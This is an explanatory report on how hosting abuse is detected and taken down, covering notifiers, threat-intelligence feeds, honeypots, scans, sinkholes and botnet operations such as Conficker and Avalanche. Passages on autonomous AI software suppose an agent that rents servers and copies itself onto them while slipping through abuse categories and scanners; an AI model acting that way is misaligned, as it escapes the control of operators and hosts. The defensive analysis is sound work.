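# Trusted notifiers and threat-intelligence feeds behind hosting takedowns

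## What happens between spotting abuse and removing it

Hosting companies rent out computers, or shares of computers, that stay connected to the internet. Some customers use them to send spam, imitate a bank's login page or control other people's infected machines, and criminals also break into servers that honest customers run. Hosts monitor their own networks to some extent and can easily notice a flood of outgoing traffic, but they learn of much of the abuse from outsiders. An outsider who reports abuse to a company able to stop it is called a notifier. Notifiers include nonprofits such as Shadowserver and Spamhaus, firms that banks pay to get fake login pages removed, government response teams, and people whose machines were attacked. They mostly want a takedown, which is the removal or suspension of a page, server, account or domain by a company that controls it.

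SSAC's *Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling in the DNS* (2021) describes a system of hundreds of thousands of independent service providers and thousands of security vendors, with no authority over all of them. (SSAC is the security committee that advises ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names.) Anyone who has to pay for part of such a system, or judge it, will want to know how much abuse would be removed without outside notifiers. A newer question is what the notifiers would see of autonomous AI software, meaning programs, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out steps without a person directing each one. These programs are not necessarily malware in the ordinary sense.

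### Addresses, networks and names

An abuse report has to identify its target, usually by IP address, the number other machines use to reach a server. The older version, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so billions of devices now share public ones through a workaround called network address translation, according to CircleID's *The Internet's Address Crisis* (2026). Customers of one host may also share an address, and blocking it to stop one of them blocks the other customers too. The newer version, IPv6, has far more addresses. *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), from M3AAWG, an industry group against messaging and malware abuse, advises hosts to give every customer a separate block of IPv6 addresses.

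Networks announce which addresses they hold through the Border Gateway Protocol. APNIC's *[Podcast] BGP in review for 2025* (2026) explains that each participating network has its own Autonomous System Number, or ASN. Abuse teams can use ASNs to group a list of ten thousand bad addresses into a much shorter list of networks. ASNs also make it easy to block a whole network, and SSAC notes that large parts of the internet may do so where abuse is widespread.

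To find out who holds an IP address, a notifier looks it up with one of the five regional internet registries, such as APNIC for Asia and the Pacific. The record should include an abuse contact, by convention a mailbox beginning with "abuse@". M3AAWG asks hosts to keep these records accurate and to list customers who hold more than a /27 (a block of 32 addresses). Smaller customers don't have to be listed, so for most rented servers the public record lists only the host.

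Domain names have a separate chain of companies. The registrant buys a name from a registrar, sometimes through a reseller, and a registry keeps the master database of all names under one ending, such as .com. Name servers translate the name into an IP address. ICANN has contracts with the registries and registrars of generic endings, while country endings such as .nl follow their own rules. These contracts require a registrar to publish an email address or web form for abuse reports and to confirm that it received each report, according to ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations*, its guidance on the April 2024 contract changes. Hosting companies have no such contract with ICANN, even though the host is often the only company that can switch the server off.

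### Feeds, blocklists, reports and takedown requests

People in the field use these four terms loosely, and some organisations produce all four. A feed is a regularly updated, machine-readable list of addresses, domains, URLs or files linked to abuse. Subscribers decide how to use it. Researchers, for example, use feeds as data. In *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022) used lists from seven suppliers to measure abuse for the European Commission.

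A blocklist is a feed that mail servers and networks use to refuse traffic. It protects those who use it, but the malicious server stays online for everyone else. According to SSAC, blocking is quick to deploy but doesn't fix the underlying problem, the lists go stale, and false positives cut off innocent services. Takedown can end the abuse itself, but it is slower and its results are inconsistent.

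An abuse report tells a particular company about a particular incident, and may not ask it to do anything. Fail2Ban, a common tool for protecting servers against password guessing, can send one automatically after a set number of failed logins. A takedown request asks the company to remove a named page, server or domain, so the sender can check afterwards whether it worked. These steps can overlap. When Spamhaus puts an address on its blocklist, for example, it also notifies the owner of the address range. But the number of entries in a feed doesn't show how many servers went offline, so readers of a notifier's annual numbers need to know what it counted.

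### One server, from detection to recheck

Suppose a criminal rents a virtual server from a reseller, registers a domain for it and uses them as a command-and-control server, which sends instructions to infected machines. Such cases are fairly common, and botnet command-and-control activity grew by 26% in the first half of 2025 and 24% in the second, according to slides from ISPCP (2026), the internet providers' constituency within ICANN.

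Someone first has to notice the abuse, for example by running captured malware and watching it contact a domain. The next step is to build a case, because to the provider all abuse is an allegation until someone proves it. SSAC lists what helps: full timestamps with time zones, proof that the domain pointed at a working address, logs of changes to the domain's records, and an argument that the conduct broke the provider's terms. A screenshot works well for a phishing page, but a botnet controller may show visitors nothing, and then the only evidence is a recording of what an infected machine did. The exact time also matters because hosts reassign addresses, so an address used for abuse last month may now belong to a harmless customer.

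The notifier then looks for the responsible company. In the simple case, the IP address leads to the host and the domain leads to the registrar. But a content delivery network, which sits in front of a website and serves copies of it, can hide the real server. Cloudflare, which runs such a network, forwards the reports it receives to the host behind it. Resellers can also obscure who is responsible by selling to other resellers, and each link in the chain adds delay. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026), a study of records that Dutch investigators seized from a hosting company, describes a reseller that told its host it could not control every client and had missed the recent reports.

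Notifiers often report abuse to every company that might be able to act on it. SSAC calls this the scattergun approach and acknowledges that it can shorten response times. But it also teaches the wrong recipients to ignore later reports, and it leads two companies to investigate the same server. SSAC suggests that the company that sold the resource should act first if the criminal bought it, and that the owner and the host should act first if the criminal broke into it. For a domain registered for abuse, notifiers would therefore contact the registrar first and then the registry, and they could also approach the web host.

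Once the host has the report, it can ignore it, pass it to the customer and wait, help with the repair, suspend the server, or end the contract, according to Bijmans and colleagues. M3AAWG recommends that the host first confirm the complaint, notify the customer, cite the terms in question, allow time for a fix and check that the fix worked. The host should then suspend customers who do not respond and end the contracts of those who keep causing trouble. If the account is fraudulent, however, M3AAWG advises the host to avoid tipping off the customer and not to let him retrieve his data. The host must therefore decide early, often on thin evidence, whether the customer is a victim or the culprit, and in our example a wrong guess gives the criminal time to move.

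SSAC treats the terms of service as a real constraint on when a host can act, because a provider that goes beyond them breaks its contract with the customer. Seven of the committee's members dissented on this and other points. They replied that providers write their own terms, and GoDaddy, a large registrar and host, reserves the right to cancel accounts at its sole discretion. I think the dissenters are right about this, at least for ordinary commercial hosts, because a host with narrow terms has usually chosen them.

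The dissenters also objected to the timetable. SSAC's main text gives each company in the chain 24 hours and the whole chain at most 96, based on what SSAC admits was a limited review of industry practice. The dissenters cited a study to argue that the useful window for phishing is only a few hours. They also said that many botnet domains are active for only a day, but gave no source. 96 hours does look too long for phishing, and faster handling is possible. Even the Dutch host, which was not especially diligent, gave customers six hours to deal with botnet controllers that Spamhaus had listed.

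Somebody has to check the page again after removal, because the host may close its ticket on the customer's word, or the criminal may restore the page a day later. Some notifiers do this, including Netcraft, a takedown firm that monitors the phishing pages it has reported.

### Who can act, and what each action leaves behind

| Who acts | What they can do | What goes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
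| Customer | Delete the content, repair the software | The abusive content and the way in | Everything, if the customer is the culprit |
| Reseller | Suspend its client | That client's service | The domain, and the reseller's other clients |
| Host | Suspend or terminate the server or account | The server and whatever else ran on it | The domain, which can point to a new server |
| Upstream network | Forward complaints, threaten to disconnect the host, or do so | A route to the host's whole network, if it disconnects | The server, reachable by any other route |
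| Registrar | Stop the domain from working | The name, its subdomains and its email | The server, under its address or another name |
| Registry | The same, or redirect the domain to a server that defenders run | The name, whichever registrar sold it | The server, as above |

Upstream networks rarely remove a single server, but they have influence because of what they could do to the host. The Dutch company, for example, passed on complaints from Level 3, a network it exchanged traffic with, possibly because it feared losing the connection.

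In our example, the action in any single row is not enough. If only the host acts, the criminal rents another machine and points the old domain at it, and the infected computers connect to the new machine. If only the registrar acts, the server keeps running, and malware that contains its numerical address can still reach it. Bayer and colleagues conclude that harmful content on a maliciously registered domain requires action at both the hosting and domain levels. For botnet controllers that use such a domain, they stress action at the domain level.

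The advice is different for hacked websites, because suspending the domain punishes its owner. Bayer and colleagues estimated that about 25% of phishing domains and 41% of malware-distribution domains in the second quarter of 2021 belonged to legitimate registrants whose sites had been hacked. Nearly all botnet-controller domains were registered for that purpose. ICANN illustrates the difference with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a five-day-old domain shows only a copy of a large bank's login page, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the second, the phishing page is on a franchisee's subdomain of a car dealership's three-year-old domain. Suspension would take down the company's email and every other franchisee's site, so the registrar asks the dealership to remove the page by a set date.

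There is less agreement on whether the registrar or the registry should act first. SSAC says the registrar normally should, because it has the contract with the registrant. The seven dissenters want registries to act immediately on domains that criminals registered themselves, citing registries that suspend such names in large numbers without ill effects. A registry can also see patterns across registrars. When malware generates a list of future domain names, the registry can redirect the ones that already exist and create the rest before the criminals do.

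A registrar that acts promptly may still remove very little, because its ICANN contract doesn't require it to act on any domain except the one reported. A criminal with fifty domains can therefore lose them one report at a time. The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) from the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, proposes requiring a registrar with good evidence against one domain to check others linked to it, for instance through the same account. The duty would cover only the registrar's own customers and would not apply to hacked domains. According to CADE, ICANN opened the proposal to 40 days of public comment, and it still needs approval from the GNSO Council and ICANN's board.

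### Which complaints come first

A host with thousands of reports has to rank them. M3AAWG published this order in 2015:

| Priority | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Critical | Child exploitation; offensive or harmful content; data theft from the corporation |
| High | Botnet command-and-control; denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic); data theft on or from the network |
| Medium | Malware drops; phishing pages and the places where phishers collect data; password-guessing attacks; data theft as client |
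| Low | Spam; advertising by spam and its supporting networks, hacking and cracking; control panels; SSH forwarding; remote file injection |
| Very low | Web defacement; exploitable services; port scanning (probing machines for open services); comment spam |
| Varies by country | Copyright and trademark complaints |

The ranking is a starting point. A massive spam campaign may deserve attention before the controller of a dormant botnet. The source of a report also matters. M3AAWG suggests a priority channel for trusted reporters, and EU law now requires priority for some of them, but a spam complaint from even the most trusted source would still wait behind a report of an ongoing denial-of-service attack.

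Every entry in M3AAWG's list of abuse types describes a harm, or a weakness that leads to one, that abuse staff already knew about in 2015. M3AAWG says the list is incomplete and will change. The entry for "offensive or harmful content" is broad but limited to content. ICANN's contracts are narrower and cover malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting users to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers one of these. CircleID's *DNS Abuse Definition* (2021) argues that most registrars and registries prefer this narrower scope because they want it limited to technical harms that they understand and can address.

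Autonomous AI software fits these categories badly. ICANN defines malware as software installed or run on a device without the user's consent. An operator who installs an agent on a server he pays for has given that consent, whatever the agent does afterward. If the agent probes other machines, the host may get a complaint about port scanning, which is near the bottom of the list. If it only rents more servers and copies itself onto them, no line in the table applies. Broad terms of service might still allow the host to remove it, but someone would have to notice the agent and explain the problem to the abuse desk.

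## Detecting malicious servers with honeypots, spam traps, scans and sandboxes

Notifiers rarely have access to the servers they report, so they have to collect evidence from outside. They set up honeypots and spam traps and wait for attackers to make contact, run captured malware in sandboxes, and scan the internet for suspicious servers. Shadowserver uses all four methods and publishes the format of its records, so it is fairly easy to see what each method can prove. It also runs sinkholes, which mainly identify infected machines.

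### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy system that records whoever attacks or probes it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, so almost any attempt is suspicious. Shadowserver's *Who we are* reports 2,750 Class C networks (blocks of 256 addresses) with honeypots and spam traps.

The usual trigger for a honeypot report is password guessing against a remote-login or file-transfer service such as SSH, telnet or FTP. SISSDEN, an EU research project, distributed its data through Shadowserver. Each record in its *Brute force report* contains the time of the attack, the attacker's software version, and the first username and password tried. If the intruder then downloads a file, the record can also include the file's URL and its hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that identifies it.

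The download is often the most useful part because it leads to a second machine. Shadowserver's *Malware URL Report* lists links from break-in attempts in the last 24 hours. Shadowserver assumes they lead to malware or controllers, but warns that a few may be harmless addresses that its software extracted from the attack code.

A login attempt on a honeypot is good evidence that a machine at the source address made the attack. Logging in requires a two-way exchange, and if the source address were forged, the honeypot's replies would go elsewhere. Darknets, which Shadowserver's *Darknet Events Report* describes as a simpler kind of honeypot, are blocks of unused addresses that only log what arrives. Their logs are weaker evidence because a single packet can carry any source address.

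Even a genuine address often belongs to someone whose device criminals have hacked. Shadowserver's *Honeypot DDoS Events Report* gets closer to the culprit by recording the address of the controller that ordered a flood of traffic. These controllers typically direct bots like Mirai, malware that infects connected devices such as cameras.

Honeypots miss attackers who work from a list of chosen targets and never contact a decoy. Attackers can also recognise and avoid decoys, for instance when thousands of supposed servers give the same slightly wrong answer.

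### Spam traps

A spam trap is an email address with no legitimate use. According to Shadowserver's *Spam URL Report*, Shadowserver and its partners have never subscribed their trap addresses to anything and have kept most of them off public lists, so they can treat all incoming mail as spam. SISSDEN's *Spam URL report* describes another kind of trap, a server that poses as an open relay (a mail server that forwards messages for anyone). Spammers find it and try to send spam through it.

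Each record contains the time, the subject, the sender's address, a link from the message and the IP address of the machine that delivered it. A host can act on the IP address because spammers can't forge it, but the sender's address proves nothing because they can write anything there. Shadowserver discards the original messages to save space, so it can't give an abuse desk the full text or headers.

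The links need more checking because spammers include genuine ones to make the malicious ones look trustworthy, and Shadowserver passes them all on. Of the four sample records that SISSDEN published, one links to a YouTube video and another, with the subject "Weight Loss 15 Pounds Easy", links to a Google Drive file. A sensible notifier would not ask for either domain to be suspended, though Google might want to remove the file. Spam traps also miss phishing by text message and email that criminals send only to selected victims.

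### Sandboxes

Analysts run suspect files in a sandbox, an isolated system, to see what the files do. Shadowserver runs 1,115,000 unique malware samples in its sandboxes every day. A record in its *Sandbox Connection Report* contains the file's hash, the address and port the file contacted, and the amount of data sent each way.

That proves little more than that the file contacted the address. Malware may load a popular website to test its internet connection, or scan thousands of random addresses for new victims. The connection report includes those scans. Shadowserver's *Sandbox URL Report* warns site owners that a request from malware may not indicate any specific malicious action. Shadowserver sends both reports only on request and rates them as low severity.

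A file may be malicious even if a sandbox run records nothing. For *BotScan*, Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,842 recent samples of malware for connected devices, each for at least three hours. Of these, 1,634 ran properly and 1,536 connected to a controller. A quarter of the samples produced no usable exchange, because the malware didn't run or its controller was dead or wouldn't respond. Malware can also check whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, stay inactive.

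### Scans

Scanners look for servers without waiting for an attack. Shadowserver probes 3.7 billion IPv4 addresses every day on 148 ports (the numbered channels, about 65,000 per address, on which services listen), and 381 million hosts respond. It also probes 1.07 billion IPv6 addresses on 77 ports, but these are a tiny fraction of all IPv6 addresses.

Shadowserver's *Post-Exploitation Framework Report* lists responding servers that run either the controllers of known malware or attack tools such as Cobalt Strike and Sliver, which intruders use to manage machines they have broken into. A record can contain the tool's name, the request that drew the response, and details of the beacon, the program Cobalt Strike places on a victim's machine. Those details include the controller's address, the licence number and the configuration file.

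Such a record proves that the software was running at that address at that time. It doesn't show who was running it or whether they had attacked anyone. Companies hire testers to break into their own networks with the same tools. Shadowserver tries to filter out these tests only for Cobalt Strike. Censys' *AdaptixC2* acknowledges that some of the servers the scanning company found running a newer, free framework almost certainly belonged to authorised testers.

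Scans miss controllers on unusual ports. Alam and colleagues counted 6,350 different ports in five years of records on controllers for connected devices. But criminals do reuse ports, and in one of the researchers' searches, scanning only the 100 most popular would have found 52% of the live controllers. Scans can also miss controllers that answer only intermittently. When the researchers probed known controllers every two days for 20 days, the median server answered one probe in ten.

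A scanner also finds only what it has been set up to look for. Recorded Future's *2022 Adversary Infrastructure Report* acknowledges that its data on controllers is biased toward known threats. Scanners can't recognise a new tool, including an AI attack tool, until someone works out how its server responds.

### Using the instruments together

Suppose a spam trap receives a fake invoice with a link. An analyst follows the link and downloads a file from a bakery's hacked website. In the sandbox, the file loads a search engine's home page and then exchanges data with a rented server every minute. That server looks like the controller, so the analyst records how it responds, scans for others that respond the same way, and finds thirty.

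The analyst now has reports to send to the owner of the machine that delivered the spam, to the bakery, to the controller's host and to the hosts of the other thirty servers. The evidence is weakest for those thirty, since nobody has seen them control anything. Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. If the analyst had mistaken the search engine for the controller, the scan would have returned many more of the search engine's machines.

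### Writing and testing a fingerprint

For the final step, the analyst needs a fingerprint, a pattern in a service's responses or traffic that identifies the software behind it. To write one, the analyst examines a copy of the software or a recording of its traffic and looks for something that ordinary servers don't do.

NCC Group's *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* describes how the security firm recognised Cobalt Strike servers by an extra space in their web responses. The firm then requested a beacon from each server, using a web address whose characters add up to a number the server accepts. Receiving a beacon is much stronger evidence of a Cobalt Strike server than the extra space alone. But the data leaves out servers that operators have hidden well or set not to hand out beacons.

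Alam and colleagues automated the process for connected-device malware. They replayed each sample's packets to its controller from a different address. For 61% of the samples, the controller accepted the packets unchanged. For another 11%, the packets needed small edits, such as a new device address, and 3% used encryption or disguises that defeated the method. The remaining 25% had produced no usable exchange.

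Their scanner opens a connection and waits five seconds in case the server sends data first, then sends the recorded packets. It counts a match only if the reply resembles one from a known controller, and it ignores replies that harmless servers also send.

The test used 528 live controllers and 800 harmless servers, some of a type that may echo what they receive. The method found 74.8% of the controllers (its recall), and 98.8% of its matches were controllers (its precision). That works out to about 395 correct matches, five false matches and 133 missed controllers.

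### The base-rate problem

Those results look excellent, but 40% of the servers in the test were controllers, and on the internet as a whole the share is minuscule. As an illustration, suppose that 4,000 controllers exist, and that a fingerprint finds all of them but also wrongly matches one address in a million. A scan of 3.7 billion addresses then gives 3,700 false hits, so only 52% of the alerts are real. Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably:

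| Illustrative assumptions | False hits | Real servers found | Real share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false match per million addresses | 3,700 | 4,000 | 52% |
| The same, but the fingerprint finds only 75% of real servers | 3,700 | 3,000 | 45% |
| One false match per million hosts that respond (381 million) | 381 | 4,000 | 91% |
| The first case, with a second check that removes 99% of false hits | 37 | 4,000 | 99% |

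A second check helps most, so NCC Group's beacon request is especially valuable. Improving the fingerprint is harder, partly because a false-match rate of one in a million is difficult to demonstrate. Five false matches among 800 harmless servers is a rate of one in 160. Even with no false matches, a test on 800 servers would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below about one in 270. Showing that it is below one in a million, at the same confidence, takes about three million harmless servers with no false matches.

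Searching where controllers are common also helps. Alam and colleagues scanned the 256-address blocks around 288 known controllers, 68,352 addresses in all. They found 382 live controllers, or about one per 180 addresses, compared with one per 925,000 in the illustration above. Three widely used feeds had missed 64 of the 382, and the researchers checked those 64 by hand.

More than half of the 382 controllers belonged to Mozi and Hajime, botnets in which infected devices pass instructions to one another. The study counts a device as a controller if it admits new bots. Reporting one of these devices may get somebody's router cleaned, but the botnet will keep running.

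### How much feeds overlap

Two feeds on the same subject can be almost entirely different. In the 2019 study *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of IP addresses every hour for almost eight months and sorted them by type of threat. Among feeds of malware servers, botnet machines, exploit attempts and spam sources, more than 97% of addresses in each category appeared in only one feed. Overlap was greater for scanning and password guessing, where 73% and 88% of addresses, respectively, appeared in only one feed. In six of the eight file-hash feeds they studied, more than 95% of the hashes appeared in no other feed. The results were similar in data from two years earlier.

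More expensive feeds did not overlap any more. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared data from two leading vendors, obtained through one researcher's internship at a customer. Vendors of this class charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For the 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, on average only 2.8% of IP addresses, 4.0% of domains and 2.5% of file hashes appeared in both vendors' data. Less than 1% of the vendors' indicators appeared in any of four free feeds.

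Newer measurements are narrower but show similar gaps. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared free blocklists with a week of real domain lookups on a research and education network, and two of the lists matched none of the same domains. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that gathers indicators from social media, and six public feeds each lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the indicators it found. Some of the missing indicators may be wrong, since a false rumour on social media would also be missing from the feeds.

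The feeds had better coverage in the work by Alam and colleagues, who found 896 live controllers across two searches. Three feeds together lacked only 112 of them (12.5%). This result probably overstates the feeds' coverage, because the researchers searched mostly next to controllers that were already on record.

### What low overlap implies about coverage

Low overlap suggests that each feed contains only a small part of the abuse. If two feeds drew independently on the same set of malicious servers, the share of feed A that also appears in feed B would estimate B's coverage. Suppose A has 1,000 entries, B has 2,000 and they have 40 in common. B contains 4% of A, so it should also contain about 4% of all the malicious servers, which would put the total near 50,000. By this reasoning, when the vendors that Bouwman and colleagues studied covered the same attacker groups, each listed only a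 few percent of what those groups were using.

Real feeds don't meet the condition. Companies with different customers see different attacks, which lowers the overlap between their feeds even if each covers its own customers well. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) gives an example from a large threat-sharing community. Existing detection systems already had 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of the COVID-related domains, in which the community had specialised.

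Copying, by contrast, raises overlap without detecting anything new. Li and colleagues could not distinguish it from independent discovery. *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell them apart by submitting programs with watermarked network indicators and watching where the watermarks reappear.

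Li and colleagues found more direct evidence of poor coverage when they compared the scan feeds with a darknet of over 16 million addresses. In three months the darknet received traffic from about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the feeds together contained 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 darknet addresses in a day, coverage was around 10%. Scanning is easy to see, so coverage of quiet controllers is probably not much better.

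Bouwman and colleagues' figures suggest that buying a second feed would add coverage, since a feed with 4% overlap consists almost entirely of new entries, though these may not be correct or relevant to the buyer. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), which examined only publicly accessible sources, uses the same figures to argue that paid feeds would add little coverage. The 14 professionals Bouwman and colleagues interviewed, who used paid data, cared less about coverage than about saving analysts' time.

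### Delays and false positives

Delay is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly when most attacks began. Li and colleagues used the time a scanner first appeared in the darknet as a substitute and found that most scan feeds had a median delay of one to three days, though one had a median of almost nine. Bouwman and colleagues compared two vendors and found that, for the few indicators both listed, the second vendor was on average more than a month behind the first, based on 44 indicators.

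Delays can be longer still for phishing domains. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared several lists with one from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, whose list was consistently the earliest. Phishunt.io, a free list, lagged it by a median of 930.8 days. This gap is probably due, at least in part, to someone reusing old domains or the list adding old data. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring repeat appearances after 30 days.

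Li and colleagues could count only obvious false positives, so their numbers are a minimum. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that no network had announced in the week before it was listed. Such addresses made up 78.7% of new entries in one spam feed, though probably on purpose, because some spam lists include unused ranges that criminals own. They also found addresses of popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, in 21 feeds. One paid malware feed contained 3,489 content delivery network addresses, which many unrelated sites share.

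Blocklist users might try to avoid such errors by acting only on addresses that appear in at least two feeds, but they would then discard more than 97% of the malware server addresses Li and colleagues collected.

Correct entries also go out of date as owners repair hacked sites and hosts reassign addresses. Feeds remove entries at very different rates. In Li and colleagues' data, the Zeus list of controllers dropped more than 70% of its entries within six days, while the Feodo list kept over 99% for the whole period. A listing is therefore weak evidence of a server's current state, and a notifier should test the server again just before reporting it. The typical controller in Alam and colleagues' study answered only one probe in ten, so one unanswered probe isn't enough to show that a controller is gone.

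## Finding infected machines by taking over botnet domains

Honeypots and scans mostly find machines that attack or control others. Sinkholes find the victims. A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive traffic which infected machines meant for their controller. It works because an infected machine has to find its controller somehow, usually by looking up a domain name. The procedure has six steps:

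1. Analysts run the malware in a sandbox, or take its code apart, to learn which domains it contacts.
2. Defenders register any of those domains that are still free. If criminals already hold one, the defenders ask the registrar or registry to hand it over, or get a court order.
3. They change the domain's records so that it leads to their own server.
4. Infected machines connect, and the server logs the time and IP address of each connection.
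5. The defenders look up which network each address belongs to and sort the log by network.
6. They send each network owner the addresses on its network, and the owner warns its customers.

Shadowserver finds infected machines by taking over botnet domains for more than 400 malware families, according to Greene's *Cybersecurity start with the basics*, and includes the results in its daily reports.

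False positives are rare, since nobody else has much reason to visit these domains. The exceptions are researchers and sandboxes running the malware, according to *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016). But each sinkhole covers only one botnet (a group of infected machines under common control), and there may be hundreds.

Taking over a domain cuts off the infected machines but doesn't remove the controller, which keeps running until police seize it or its host shuts it down. Sinkhole data therefore goes mostly to the victims' internet providers. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) used darknet data to locate devices infected with Mirai, and found 87.6% of the addresses in home broadband networks and only 0.22% in hosting networks. Hosting companies also appear in sinkhole data on other malware.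 Van Eeten and colleagues were puzzled to find several among the most infected Dutch networks, because the malware infects Windows PCs. They suggested that customers might be running Windows on rented servers or routing traffic from their own PCs through those servers.

### Domain-generation algorithms

Many criminals use a domain-generation algorithm so that defenders can't cut off their malware by taking over a single domain. The algorithm is a formula that typically turns the date into a list of domain names. Every infected machine computes the day's list and tries the names on it, and the criminals compute the same list and register one of the names. Defenders who have extracted the formula from the malware can compute the lists too, even for next year. But they have to register or block every name before its date arrives, because the criminals need only one to reach the infected machines.

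Early versions of Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows machines in late 2008, generated 250 domain names a day. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how a security firm called Support Intelligence registered 500 names a day, at first with its own money. In February 2009 Microsoft, ICANN, several registries and others announced a joint effort, later called the Conficker Working Group, and the registries began blocking the names. Later that month a new version appeared that used 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains, which raised the yearly total from about 91,000 names to more than 18 million.

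The group now needed help from more than 100 registries, and some country-domain registries refused to block anything without a court order. It also had to check the lists for names that somebody already owned. Small errors on two occasions in March let the attackers move part of the botnet to the new version, according to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. Infected machines running that version could also pass updates directly to each other, so blocking names could no longer stop every update. In April the attackers used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software to close to a million people.

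The defenders could count the infected machines but couldn't order them to delete the worm, because Conficker accepted only code signed with its authors' key.

### Counting addresses and counting machines

A sinkhole logs IP addresses, and their number can be well above or below the number of infected machines. Three infected computers behind one home router with a fixed address appear as a single address, while one infected computer can appear as many if its provider changes its address every night.

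| | Machines | Addresses in one day | Addresses in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family sharing a router | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Two people with changing addresses | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The daily count is too low and the weekly count is three times too high. The size of the error also varies by country. Asghari and colleagues report that Dutch subscribers can keep an IP address for months, while German subscribers typically get a new one every 24 hours, so a weekly count overstates infections in Germany. They used hourly counts, which miss machines that are switched off but allow a fairer comparison between countries. Yearly totals are almost useless for measuring a botnet's size. The Conficker sinkhole logged 120 million addresses in 2013, but the botnet had only about a million machines by the following year.

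Some malware also records details of the machine itself. For victims of StealC, a program that steals passwords, Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026) lists 384,781 hardware identifiers, 364,057 IP addresses and 352,906 computer names. The three figures are close, but this may be partly because machines that shared an address offset machines whose address changed.

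### Avalanche, Emotet and Operation Endgame

Avalanche was a criminal platform that provided controllers for about 20 kinds of malware. Before police moved against it in late November 2016, Germany's Fraunhofer institute worked out which domains the malware might use over the next year. Shadowserver coordinated the seizure or blocking of about 832,000 of these domains, across 60 top-level domains and 57 jurisdictions, according to its *Avalanche 1,2,3…*.

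Separately, police seized 39 servers, and hosting providers took another 221 offline after receiving abuse notifications, according to Eurojust (2017), the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. Abuse notifications therefore led to 85% of the server removals, even in an operation in which police searched 37 premises.

The lists of generated names have to be renewed each year. By December 2018 the total had passed 2.4 million domains, and the operation was still protecting more than 2 million addresses a day, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. A sinkhole may therefore have to run for years. Some of the addresses came from Andromeda, a malware family added in 2017, so the daily figure doesn't show how many of the original victims had cleaned their machines.

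Criminals used Emotet to install other malware. Infected machines found its control servers through lists of IP addresses, so seizing domains would have achieved little. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the control servers and redirected the infected machines to police servers. German police then used that connection to distribute an update that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. A new version appeared that November.

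Operation Endgame is an ongoing series of international police actions. The first, in May 2024, targeted programs that load other malware onto victims' machines, and a second round in May 2025 added password stealers. The third round was announced on 13 November 2025, and its targets included Rhadamanthys, by then one of the leading password stealers. Police seized 20 domains, searched 11 locations and arrested the suspected main operator of another program, VenomRAT, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*.

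Shadowserver's *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2025) lists 525,303 addresses in 226 countries. Press reports gave matching figures but described them as 525,000 victims, although Shadowserver had counted addresses, not people or machines. In December, additional seized data raised the count to 567,215 addresses in 228 countries. Shadowserver believes some of the addresses belong to researchers and sandboxes.

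These addresses came from the criminals' databases, which police had seized, rather than from a sinkhole. The records run from 14 March to 11 November 2025, so the oldest were eight months old when the first warnings went out. A provider would need its own logs to work out which customer had each address at the time. A late warning is still useful because the customer can change the stolen passwords.

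### Whether warnings lead to clean machines

Conficker is a good test of clean-up because its creators had abandoned it, so infection counts mostly reflect what owners and providers did. Asghari and colleagues followed it in 62 countries until 2014. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year, so they took about 18 months to halve. Several countries had national centres that collected infection data and warned users through their providers, but clean-up there was no faster than elsewhere (p = 0.54).

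Providers may have ignored Conficker because it could do little without its controller. If so, they missed machines with other problems. About 15% of the addresses in the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a botnet that steals login details, also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. The overlap was 6% when the researchers matched addresses day by day.

One of the national schemes was AbuseHUB, a Dutch clearinghouse that collects feeds of infected machines and passes each member the data on its own network. Nine internet providers founded it with the .nl registry and the national research network. The economics ministry, which had helped fund it, commissioned an evaluation from van Eeten and colleagues. They used a spam trap and data from several botnets to compare the Netherlands with 61 other countries, Dutch providers with providers abroad, and members with non-members.

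Dutch providers mostly ranked between 50th and 60th out of 60 countries, where 60th is the cleanest. Members improved faster than non-members. Their share of Dutch infections fell from around 80% in 2010 to 61% in 2015, although the 2010 figure came from an earlier study with fewer data sources.

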